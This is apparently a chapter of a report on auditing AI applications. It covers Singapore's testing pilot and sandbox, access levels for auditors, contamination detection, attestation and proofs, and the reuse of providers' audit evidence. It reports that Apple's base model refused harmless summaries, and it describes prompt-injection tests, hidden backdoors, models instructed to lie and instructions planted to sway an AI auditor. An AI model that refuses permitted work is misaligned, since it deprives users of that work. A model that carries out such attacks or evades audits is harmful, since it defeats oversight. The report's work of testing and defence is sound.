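Guardrails AI generated about 100 multi-turn conversations for each topic in the airport's knowledge base. It used separate automated judges to check for invented answers, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. The judge for invented answers split each reply into claims and checked whether the knowledge base supported them. The judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment before their decisions matched what the airport wanted, and people then reviewed a sample from every topic. The testers also changed their priorities partway through, after noticing recurring problems in the conversations. That is sensible for finding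 faults, but it makes the overall failure rates harder to interpret, because the later tests concentrated on areas where problems had already appeared.

The case study calls 100 conversations per topic statistically robust, but even if none of them failed, the failure rate for that topic could still be about 3%. The test also used the same knowledge base as the source of the questions and the standard for the answers. If it listed the wrong terminal for an airline, AskMax could repeat the mistake and pass.

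PRISM Eval's part of the work alone took the airport about 50 hours, the tester 50 hours, and the chatbot's developer, who had to connect the two systems, a week. PRISM Eval then upgraded its platform during the pilot, which broke the earlier test scripts.

### A volunteer fact-checking service

CheckMate is a volunteer-run service in which people send suspicious messages or images over WhatsApp and receive a short note on whether to trust them. An agent decides whether to search the web, open a page or scan a link, and keeps going until it is confident enough to write its report. AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) reports that the agent had helped check more than 5,800 submissions.

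Scammers benefit if the fact-checking agent labels a fraudulent message as genuine or stops working altogether. The British firm Advai tested for both, as well as for harmful output, in three stages. It began with 450 prompts from existing benchmarks. Its experts then wrote 386 prompts of their own, covering text, images and images with captions. Finally, it used language models to produce 380 variations on the experts' prompts and ran many of them repeatedly, for a total of 1,112 queries. This took 137 hours of Advai's time, including 115 hours of human evaluation.

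The benchmarks predicted CheckMate's robustness poorly because they test a general-purpose model, whereas CheckMate accepts a narrow range of inputs and checks both inputs and outputs. Advai found that it resisted a variety of attacks and attributed this more to its design than to the choice of language model. For example, the service handles one message at a time, so an attacker cannot gradually manipulate it over a long conversation. Advai also noted that a successful attack has to fool both the agent and the person who receives the message, and a scam altered to get past the software may no longer convince its victim.

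This is encouraging for organisations that depend on someone else's model, because they control the design around it. But Advai published no success rates, so "resisted a variety of attacks" could cover a wide range of results. Publishing details of the internal design can help an attacker, so an auditor could give the full account to the deployer and publish only the scope, effort and overall rates.

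### The missing results

AI Verify Foundation and IMDA did not ask for the results of any test. The hospital's results are confidential, and the airport's case study gives no failure rates. The pilot is good evidence of how organisations test these applications and what obstacles they face, but it provides almost no evidence of how safe the applications were. It also doesn't show which methods work best. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the airport's 27,000 automated prompts found more serious faults than a few hundred carefully written ones would have.

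Resaro tested an anti-money-laundering assistant for the pilot. Its report, *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, says, without giving scores, that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented content in different systems, depending on the prompt and the subject. A deployer therefore can't rely on another company's good result with the same model.

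Outside the pilot, too, it is common to publish the testing method without the results. Resaro tested Singapore Airlines' public search assistant with 2,800 questions, about two-thirds of them entirely synthetic. It checked the final answers first, then the search and writing steps separately. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* explains the method clearly but reports no scores. Its only specific figure, a completeness of 0.95, is an example of how to read the measure.

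### The sandbox since July 2025

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Engagements last up to three months and end with a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). An application must add something new to the organisers' knowledge. Taking part does not bring regulatory approval.

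AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. That total appears to include the pilot's 17, since the foundation lists 13 new case studies. The new applications include a hiring agent, a chatbot that offers emotional support to children, and an accounting product that uses autonomous agents. Changi General Hospital took part again, with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses.

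The organisers have also tried to make testing more consistent. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, pilot participants had asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. AI Verify Foundation's *News* reports that the foundation has since accredited its first testing firms. The accreditation covers a firm's competence at particular kinds of test and does not certify the applications the firm tests.

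Some of the new case studies address problems that the pilot barely touched. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* notes that when Knovel Engineering tested a voice chatbot that trains medical students, fixing one problem sometimes caused another elsewhere. A developer who repeats only the tests that failed would miss the new problem. Resaro's test of LawNet AI, a legal research tool, showed how quickly an answer key can become wrong. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* explains that newer decisions can supersede older cases, and that slightly reframing a question can change the correct answer.

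AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* is the most detailed of these studies on hidden instructions. It covers a tool from ST Engineering that analyses news and predicts how people will react to it. The testing firm AIDX placed adversarial instructions inside otherwise neutral news transcripts, then compared two commercial safety filters on the same cases. Human reviewers read every output. The participants concluded that biased or manipulative material within the news was a greater danger than users who attack the tool directly. The work took ST Engineering 18 days and AIDX 29, far more than most of the pilot's tests.

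AIDX mainly measured the share of cases in which the output showed none of the defined risks. A tool that returned nothing could score very well, and the application did sometimes refuse or return an empty analysis. AIDX could see only the application's inputs and outputs, so it often could not tell whether the model, the surrounding software or the safety filter had caused a refusal.

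## How much can an auditor learn without seeing inside the model?

A log of the safety filter's decisions would have shown the cause of many of the refusals that AIDX could not explain in ST Engineering's news tool. Producing the log would have required access to the application, which AIDX lacked, but not access to the model.

### Access to the model and access to the application

Access to a foundation model comes in degrees. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Some model providers also reveal the probability the model gave each possible next word. With deeper access, the auditor can see the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reserves "white-box access" for a full view of the model's internals and the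 ability to train it further. It also defines "outside-the-box access" as information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data, source code and internal test results.

Access to the application covers what surrounds the model. For the interview scorer, the two kinds divide as follows:

| What the auditor sees | Who can grant it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
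| System prompt and filter rules | Software company | What the application told the model to do |
| Retrieved passages and intermediate steps | Software company | Whether a bad score began with the wrong scoring guide |
| Scores, cut-offs and candidates' reported sex and race | Employer | Pass rates for each group |
| Word probabilities | Model provider | How close the model came to giving a different score |
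| Activations and weights | Model provider | What information the model represents internally |
| Training data | Model provider | Whether the model had already seen the test items |

The software company and the employer are free to give the auditor their own prompts, logs and records. Access to anything else depends on the model provider, which has no contract with the auditor. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that even specialists who test the most capable models for dangerous abilities often get only black-box access, and have days rather than weeks to use it. An employer's auditor should therefore not expect to see the weights.

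*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how much each party can find out. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be a planted instruction, a corrupted document, a model update or poisoned training data. The firm can search its logs, prompts and documents, and can replay the parts it controls. It cannot check for poisoned training data, but the model provider can. A regulator with only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause, perhaps by studying a substitute model, and can be much less confident of the answer.

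The firm's advantage depends on what it saved, and applications often discard the full text they sent to the model once it replies. An employer that wants an auditable interview scorer has to arrange for the software company to keep that text from the start.

The usual labels don't show these differences. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the firm's position "grey-box access", but Casper and colleagues use that phrase for a partial view of the model's internals, so an audit report is clearer if it lists what the auditor saw.

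### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of a language model's possible inputs, so they rely on guesses about which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They cannot study an input or output filter separately from the model. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

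White-box access adds methods that do not depend on guessing. An auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would move the model most towards a failure, or train the model further to see whether a supposedly removed ability returns. The auditor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose the auditor is checking whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If nobody can tell from the model's activations which kind of user it is answering, that is stronger evidence that it does not adjust its answers than failing to find examples by asking it many questions.

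The same idea applies to hiring. Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender in models' activations, but finding a direction does not by itself prove that a model used it in a decision. The auditor still has to change something and see whether the decision changes.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, and that whether they need more depends on the question. Access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's untrained "skeleton" can reveal careless work, but the same data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently. Only the trained model shows how the system will behave. Black-box tests also expose few trade secrets, work on different models without redesign and can cover situations that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot learn from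 queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

To decide how much evidence an audit needs, they suggest treating the audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. The presumption matters most when data are thin, as in the earlier hiring example, where the interval for the impact ratio was 0.59 to 1.09. Those data would not overturn a presumption that the tool meets the four-fifths rule, but they would also not be enough if the employer had to prove that it does. In either case, data on more applicants would help, but seeing the model's weights would not.

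Casper and colleagues disagree with Cen and Alur less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues mostly want to find hidden or rare failures in a model, while Cen and Alur mostly want to test a defined claim about a system. For applications, one of the strongest objections to black-box audits is easy to address, because the software company can let an auditor test the company's filters separately without the model provider's help.

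### Measuring what more access buys

Until recently, people argued about this largely from principle. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how audit results change with access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power. Cen also co-wrote the defence of black-box access, but not all of the results favour it.

For each of three tasks, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it had and the number of layers of the audited model it could see, and ran each combination 64 times. The method requires the right answers and full access to the audited models, so researchers can use it in the laboratory to learn what auditors need, but an auditor could not use it on a closed model.

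**Estimating a fairness gap.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with five numbers as input, including a 0 or 1 for a person's group. The probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups, using 4 to 100 queries. With all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The benefit of more queries is substantial, because if the true gap were 0.10, an error of 0.05 would be half of it.

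This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone, and the main problem is having too few of them.

**Detecting substituted responses.** In this test, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 more five-input classifiers. For each substitute, they chose the closest input to the original that reversed the model's decision with similar confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. A score of 0.50 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1.00 is perfect.

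With only the yes-or-no output, the probes scored about 0.50 however many queries they had. On average, seeing the model's raw numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer closest to the input 0.05. Together, these average gains bring the probes' score to only about 0.69, so even deep access often left considerable doubt, although the best combinations did better. A developer could in principle fake the internal values too, but that is harder than changing one answer.

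**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probes had to distinguish honest replies from lies the models were instructed to tell. A single hidden layer provided most of the benefit of access. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data. On one kind, the probes for two models did no better than chance. A lie detector that needs white-box access may therefore fail on lies the auditor did not anticipate.

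The fairness and substitution results come from classifiers with five inputs, so their numbers do not apply to an application built on a language model. A hundred queries can cover a five-number input reasonably well, but they barely sample the interview answers candidates might give. A language model may also return different outputs for the same input, unlike the classifiers. The explanation for the fairness result still applies, because pass rates are averages of outputs whatever produces them. An auditor who wants to compare men's and women's pass rates should ask the employer for more records before asking the model provider for activations.

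The substitution result is harder to apply. A written reply contains much more information than a yes or no, and a reason that describes the wrong candidate would reveal a crude substitution. A score from 1 to 5 with no reason is much closer to the experiment. Access to the application can sometimes substitute for access to the model, because the auditor can send test candidates through the employer's ordinary account, mixed in with real ones, so that the software company cannot tell which responses to fake. The experiment did not include this defence.

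### Questions that queries alone cannot settle

More queries are no substitute for other evidence on questions like these:

| Question | Why queries fall short | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Were the test items in the training data? | A model can answer correctly with or without having seen them | The model provider's training records, or new test items |
| Does the model have a backdoor? | The auditor may never hit on the trigger | White-box searches and training records, though neither is certain to find it |
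| Why did the model give this score? | Its stated reason may not be the real one | Controlled changes to the input, and the model's activations |
| Did the advertised model produce this answer? | Another model may give the same answer | A verifiable record from the computer that ran it |
| Did the developer take reasonable care? | Outputs do not show what the developer knew or tried | Documents, interviews and internal test results |

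The test items in any public benchmark may have been in the model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and they have tried hard to detect it from outside the model.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) present the most recent method in *Uncovering the Tells*. They prompt the model to continue a document from a chosen point, first with only the preceding text and then with extracts from similar documents added in front. The extracts usually help if the document is new to the model, but tend to interfere if the model has memorised it. Only about one word position in ten changes when the extracts are added, so the method targets 16 promising positions in each document, which takes at most 3,200 queries for 100 documents. On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen collections with an average AUROC of 0.95, almost as well as the best method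 that uses word probabilities.

The test worked much less well on commercial models. It did not clearly separate older material from 2026 material on Kimi and DeepSeek models. It was unreliable on two Claude models because they mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. The test also requires the auditor to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow on newer models. Lau and colleagues caution that black-box evidence cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data.

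Methods that use word probabilities have problems too. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of these methods on 25 models and got the right result in only 201 of 335 tests (60%). One method gave false alarms when the suspected material differed in style from the comparison material. Another could not distinguish the part of a benchmark used for training from the part held back. They conclude that such tests cannot yet replace open records of where training data came from.

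A negative result is especially hard to interpret. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that "no evidence" may mean a clean benchmark or a weak test. They give an approximate formula for the smallest contaminated share that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items tested, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If e is 0.5 and the benchmark has 300 items, the result is about 29%. A model that has seen a quarter of the benchmark could therefore still have a good chance of passing. If seeing an item leaves no trace in the outputs, e is zero and more queries will not help, however many the auditor makes.

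Even this formula is only a rough guide. The sample sizes it produced missed their target in all nine settings that passed the researchers' validity checks. Estimating e also requires items that the model is known to have seen, and an auditor of a closed model rarely has any.

Testing on recent, unpublished interviews is easier than detecting whether a test has been contaminated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that no detector can certify that a test will stay uncontaminated, so the employer has to keep replacing the interviews.

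### Checking a claim without disclosing the secret

Model providers have good reasons to protect weights and training data, and auditors have good reasons to keep their test questions private. Ordinary arrangements can partly satisfy both. Casper and colleagues describe secure rooms on the developer's premises, confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing, and interfaces that let auditors run white-box analyses without copying the model. These arrangements depend more on the model provider's consent than on new technology.

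Trusted hardware is a technical alternative. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's operator. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. Someone elsewhere can check this statement against the hardware maker's key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to test a private model with private questions. The auditor sends in encrypted test code and data, and the model provider sends in the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result that includes digital fingerprints of the model and the test. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can check that the fingerprints match, which confirms that the audited model gave the answer.

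Their prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at under 2 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of the GPU, but its listed prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost ratio for the processor without the enclave. Compression also changed the model being tested, reducing its accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark from 58.9% to 51.4%.

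Hardware has improved a great deal since then. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends to model weights, prompts and the links between several GPUs. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for one with 70 billion. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production services on such hardware. The slowdown is small partly because the hardware does not protect against physical tampering, so customers still have to trust the cloud company that houses the machines, as well as the chip maker.

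The hardware is therefore close to ready, but routine audits that use it are not. An attestation can show that a particular model scored, say, 95% on a particular test, but not that the test was any good.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. They let one party prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly, without revealing the secret data it used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing systems by what they prove: that a certain model produced an output, that a developer performed each training step as claimed, or that the training or the finished model has some stated property.

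*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the huge amount of computation needed to prove every training step. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights, then proves how well that model performs on text the auditor has chosen. For a short text of 512 tokens, proving the operations the method covered took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. *NanoZK* (2026), which aims to prove which model answered a live query, is at an earlier stage. It measured proofs only for small pieces of a model and projected the performance for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Neither result is near what a busy commercial service would need.

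Mathematical proofs also cannot settle a question such as "Do these instructions tell the model to favour younger candidates?" *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) addresses such questions by placing a language-model auditor inside an enclave, where the auditor reads the private files but may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most 2 bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits, far too little to copy a codebase. Rowstron tried the system on the code for 21 published research papers.

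This method is better suited to auditing the application than the model. The software company could let an employer's auditor check its prompts and filters this way without showing them to anyone, and would not need the model provider's permission to open the model. But in the mode meant for harder questions, the auditor sends some of the private material to an outside model provider. The owner of the files can also plant instructions in them to influence the verdict. The system keeps a tamper-evident record of this but cannot prevent it.

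## What evidence can a deployer take over from the model provider?

The model provider has already tested its own model and may have paid outsiders to examine its security. An employer would save a great deal of work by relying on that evidence instead of repeating the tests. To rely on it, the employer needs to see the results, and the results need to apply to the model as the interview scorer uses it.

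### Three layers of audit

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) divides auditing into three audits that inform one another. Mökander and others first proposed this scheme in *Auditing large language models* (2023).

A governance audit examines the model provider as an organisation. The auditor reviews how the provider manages risk, identifies who is responsible for what, and records how the provider developed the model. This requires access to the provider's staff, documents and facilities.

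A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before anyone builds it into a product. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing how well the model performs, how it handles unexpected inputs and how easily someone could extract its training data.

An application audit examines the product in two parts. The functionality audit checks that the product's purpose is legal and fits the uses the provider intended for the model. The impact audit measures how the product affects people before and after launch.

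| From | To | What passes | Interview example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Application audit | Intended and prohibited uses of the model | Whether the provider allows its model to assess job candidates |
| Model audit | Application audit | The model's characteristics and known limitations | Whether the model is weaker in a language that some candidates speak |
| Application audit | The provider's engineers | Logs of what the application produced | Answers that the scorer misread |
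| Application audit | Governance audit | Reports of effects on people | Whether the provider acts on problems that customers report |

The governance audit covers only the model provider. The 2023 article allows for similar audits of companies further down the chain, but the later chapter leaves them out to keep the scheme practical. This is a gap for the interview scorer, because the audit would not find process failures at the employer or the software company, such as an outdated scoring guide or an untested change to the prompt.

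### When the upper layers are missing

Mökander and colleagues propose this auditing scheme but acknowledge that the institutions needed to support such independent audits do not yet exist. The full report of a governance audit would normally go to the provider's directors and stay private, so the scheme calls for separate reports to regulators and application developers.

Without such a report, the interview scorer's auditor can still check whether the law allows the employer to use the tool, and can read the provider's published usage policy. But the auditor cannot tell whether the software company has ignored a known weakness of the model, because nobody has disclosed which weaknesses are known. The auditor has to search for them, which takes longer and will probably miss the rare ones.

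The impact audit needs almost no change, because the auditor examines only the system's effects, not its design. Mökander and colleagues argue that the three audits provide effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. This claim, like the similar one in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is convincing when auditors are looking for hidden behaviour but too strong when they are measuring pass rates.

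Coordination would also help with repairs. If the scorer is biased against one group, the software company can change its prompt or filters, but only the provider can retrain the model. Without a governance audit, no outsider checks whether the provider addresses the problem.

### What model providers supply now

Providers publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model, its intended uses and its test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* reviewed outside testing of the most capable models as of December 2025. It found that system cards vary widely in how they describe this testing, often omit the methods, and sometimes do not name the testers. Most of the tests examined what a model could do, and few examined the provider's controls.

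Many large suppliers also offer reports and certificates on how they manage security and AI. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over security and related matters. ISO 27001 certificates cover information security management, and ISO 42001 certificates cover AI management. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a checklist from an industry body, has auditors confirm that such reports cover the systems used to train and run models. Auditors also confirm that outsiders repeat the assessment every year and that the provider has fixed earlier problems. A company that sends candidates' answers to a provider's servers needs a certificate that covers those servers, not just the provider's offices.

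Outside reviews of a provider's own safety report are less common. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites one example, in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude models might commit sabotage.

The software company could use each of these documents for some purposes but not others:

| Document | What the software company could use | What it could not conclude |
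|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | Intended uses, known limitations, and the languages and tasks tested | How accurately the model scores interviews with the company's prompt and filters |
| SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate | Evidence that the provider protects candidates' answers, if the scope includes the service the company buys | Whether the scores are accurate or fair |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Evidence that the provider has an organised process for managing AI risks | Whether a particular model performs well |
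| METR's review | An outside opinion on rare behaviour that tests of the scorer would be unlikely to trigger | Anything about impact ratios, or about another provider's model |

Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to find, and they can help the software company draw up a shortlist of models. But they are among the hardest evidence to apply, because a small difference between two models on a general test is a weak reason to expect the same difference on interview answers. Mökander and colleagues also warn that some benchmarks are so narrow or easy that they exaggerate a model's abilities, and that companies may tailor a model to any measure that becomes popular.

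### Why model-level results may not transfer

A provider tests its model with its own prompts and settings. The deployer uses a different prompt, and even a small addition can change the results. In experiments by Karvonen and Marks, a paragraph about company culture undid an instruction against bias. The deployer's filters can also change the results, because removing names may reduce bias, but removing too much could delete part of a good answer.

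Model-level results may understate or overstate an application's risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but still contribute to harm when it works as an agent that uses several tools in a row. Conversely, good controls around a model with worrying tendencies can keep the risk low.

The users may differ too. Suppose a model card reports 97% accuracy on a test in which 90% of the questions are in English, and the model gets 98.5% of the English questions right. Its accuracy on the others is then

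(97% − 0.9 × 98.5%) ÷ 0.1 = 83.5%

If half of an employer's candidates answer in those other languages, the expected accuracy is 0.5 × 98.5% + 0.5 × 83.5%, or 91%. The same model's error rate triples from 3% to 9%.

The software company can do this calculation only if the provider publishes results for each language. Even then, the calculation corrects only for a different mix of users. A new prompt may change the accuracy within every language, so the company still has to run its own tests. The provider's figures are most useful for deciding what to test, and bad results help more with this than good ones. For example, if the provider reports that its model performs poorly in Malay, the company can test Malay first.

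The company also has to check that the document covers the version of the model it buys. A provider may run several versions at once, including cheaper ones, previews and versions for particular customers. A favourable result for the best-known version may not apply to the others.

### A benchmarked model that developers could not use

Sometimes the provider's published results describe a version that customers cannot use. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026), Pandey, Pandey and Raghu tested the language model that Apple builds into its devices and lets other companies use in their apps. Apple's technical report gives results for a private version with an adapter, an added component that specialises the model for a task such as summarising. Outside developers get only the base model, which has about 3 billion parameters.

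The researchers compared the base model with three open models of similar size:

| Test | Apple's base model | The three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers to 110 questions with a false premise | 69% | 7% to 26% |
| Refusals to summarise 310 harmless texts | 18% | 0% |
| Summaries that an LLM judge found faithful to the source | 86% | 68% to 81% |

The base model did well on the summaries, but it too often answered questions that had no answer and refused harmless tasks. Apple's more permissive setting for developers had almost no effect on the refusals. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% whether it was right or wrong, so a deployer could not use it to spot mistakes.

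Pandey and colleagues then tried a remedy that needs no access to the model's internals. They asked each question five times and withheld the answer unless the replies agreed closely enough. On 103 factual questions, the percentages they report imply that confident wrong answers fell from 59 to 5. But the system answered only 29 questions, so right answers also fell, from 44 to 24. A developer could accept fewer answers where mistakes are serious and a person can handle the unanswered cases. The remedy would suit the interview scorer less, because every candidate needs a decision.

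The researchers could not test Apple's private version, so the study does not show how far the two versions differ or that Apple's figures are wrong. They also did not record which software build they tested, so the results are hard to check after an update. The error rates of a small model on a phone or laptop are a poor guide to those of the much larger models that providers host. But the software company has the same practical problem if a provider's system card describes settings that ordinary customers do not get.

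### How accountants handle outsourced services

Accountants have long dealt with evidence held by their clients' suppliers. For example, a manufacturer may pay another company to run its payroll, and that company may host its software with a cloud provider. The manufacturer's auditor needs to know that the payroll figures are reliable but cannot audit every company involved.

Under the international standard for these cases, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), the payroll company commissions a report that its customers' auditors can use. If the report uses the inclusive method, the examiner also covers the cloud company's relevant controls. If it uses the carve-out method, the report describes what the cloud company does but excludes its controls from the examination. The examiner still checks how the payroll company monitors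 its supplier, for example by reading an assurance report on the cloud company.

A carve-out report must list the types of controls it expects the supplier to have, according to *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a guide to the equivalent American reports by the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The report also identifies the controls that customers must run themselves. For example, a payroll system cannot produce correct wages if the manufacturer using it enters the wrong hours.

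These reports come in two types. In a type 1 report, the examiner gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. In a type 2 report, the examiner also tests whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the tests and results. A customer who wants to know whether a control worked needs a type 2 report.

The standard itself covers only controls that affect customers' financial reporting, but an examiner could borrow its structure for the interview scorer. The inclusive method would require the model provider to open its controls to the software company's examiner, which a small customer is unlikely to achieve. A carve-out report is more realistic, and might divide the controls like this:

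| Control | Who runs it | Treatment in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Remove names before the model reads an answer | Software company | Examined and tested |
| Test every change to the prompt | Software company | Examined and tested |
| Review the model provider's security report each year | Software company | Examined and tested |
| Keep candidates' answers out of model training | Model provider | Listed as an assumption |
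| Keep the scoring guide up to date | Employer | Listed as the customer's job |
| Have a recruiter read each answer before rejecting anyone | Employer | Listed as the customer's job |

The carve-out excludes the provider's controls but not the model's behaviour. Any test of the interview scorer's output also tests the model, because the model produces the score. The software company can therefore offer direct evidence about its scores while admitting that it has only the provider's statements about training data and security.

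Financial auditors have often misused these reports. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects American auditors and publishes a standard, *AS 2601*, on companies that outsource such work. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2017), PCAOB inspectors found that some auditors obtained a supplier's report without evaluating whether it contained enough evidence, and that others did not test the controls that the customer was supposed to run. An employer could make both mistakes by filing the software company's report without reading it.

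Carve-outs can also accumulate. The software company's report may leave out the model provider, whose own report may leave out the cloud company that hosts the model. Both reports could be favourable even if nobody had examined the cloud company. The employer therefore needs to follow the exclusions down the chain and decide which it can accept.

### Dividing the work for a hosted model

The Cloud Security Alliance divides responsibility for AI in much the same way. Its guidelines for model providers have companion volumes for the other two roles. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers application developers, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers deployers.

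The application developer sorts every control into those it runs, those it inherits from a supplier and those it leaves to the customer. The deployer then obtains this list, asks about anything unclear and documents its own share. Independent assessment, for example, means something different for each role:

| Role | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Outside assessments cover the training, data and deployment systems |
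| Application developer | Outside assessments cover risks specific to AI, and the hosting service has had its own security audit |
| Deployer | The organisation has its own use of AI assessed and does not rely solely on its suppliers' audits |

This is a good way to find a control that each company thought another was running. However, the guidelines are mainly about security, and an auditor should not expect them to cover fairness equally well. When auditing a provider's model development, the auditor confirms that each sampled model had a bias assessment before release. The matching check for application developers covers prompt injection, data leaks and other security problems but does not mention bias, so a software company could pass it without calculating an impact ratio.

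Some controls are also poorly suited to hosted models. One requires regularly comparing a model's digital fingerprint with an earlier one to detect unauthorised changes. The software company cannot do this because it never receives the model's files. It can list the control as inherited, but then it needs evidence that the provider performs it.

### Audits of frontier developers

Independent audits of model providers could supply some of the missing evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four levels of assurance for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. A higher level means that the auditor is more confident in its conclusions, even if it concludes that the company's safeguards are poor.

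| Level | Typical work | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months, testing one system and largely trusting the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
| 2 | Several months, with staff interviews, internal documents and repeats of some company tests | Test results that the company selected because they looked good | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample |
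| 3 | Several years of monitoring, with full access | Large training runs that the company did not disclose | Highly sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous verification, including checks on hardware | Deliberate deception | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It describes level 1 as the best existing practice, with METR's review of Anthropic's report among the first examples. It projected that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that level 3 might be by early 2027 if investment began soon.

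The rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 and $1 million or more for level 2. No ordinary employer would pay that to check one hiring tool, but if 10,000 customers shared the cost of a $1 million audit, each would pay $100.

A deployer could learn from a level 2 audit whether the provider ran the tests it reported and followed its own rules before releasing the model. The auditors would also check that the model they examined was the one in use, which could prevent a mismatch like the one with Apple's model. A level 1 audit would provide much less evidence, because the auditors would take most of the provider's statements on trust.

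Even the highest level would leave much of the employer's problem unsolved. The audits would focus on misuse, unintended behaviour that could do large-scale harm, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Auditors might never notice a small gap between men's and women's interview scores. The proposal also leaves out companies that only build on someone else's model, so the software company's prompt and filters would still need a separate audit.

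The employer might not see the full findings either. Under the proposal, the complete report goes to the provider's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders may get a summary or redacted version. That version would be useful to a deployer only if it identified at least the models and settings examined, the level of assurance, and the changes that would make the findings out of date.

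### Why providers withhold information

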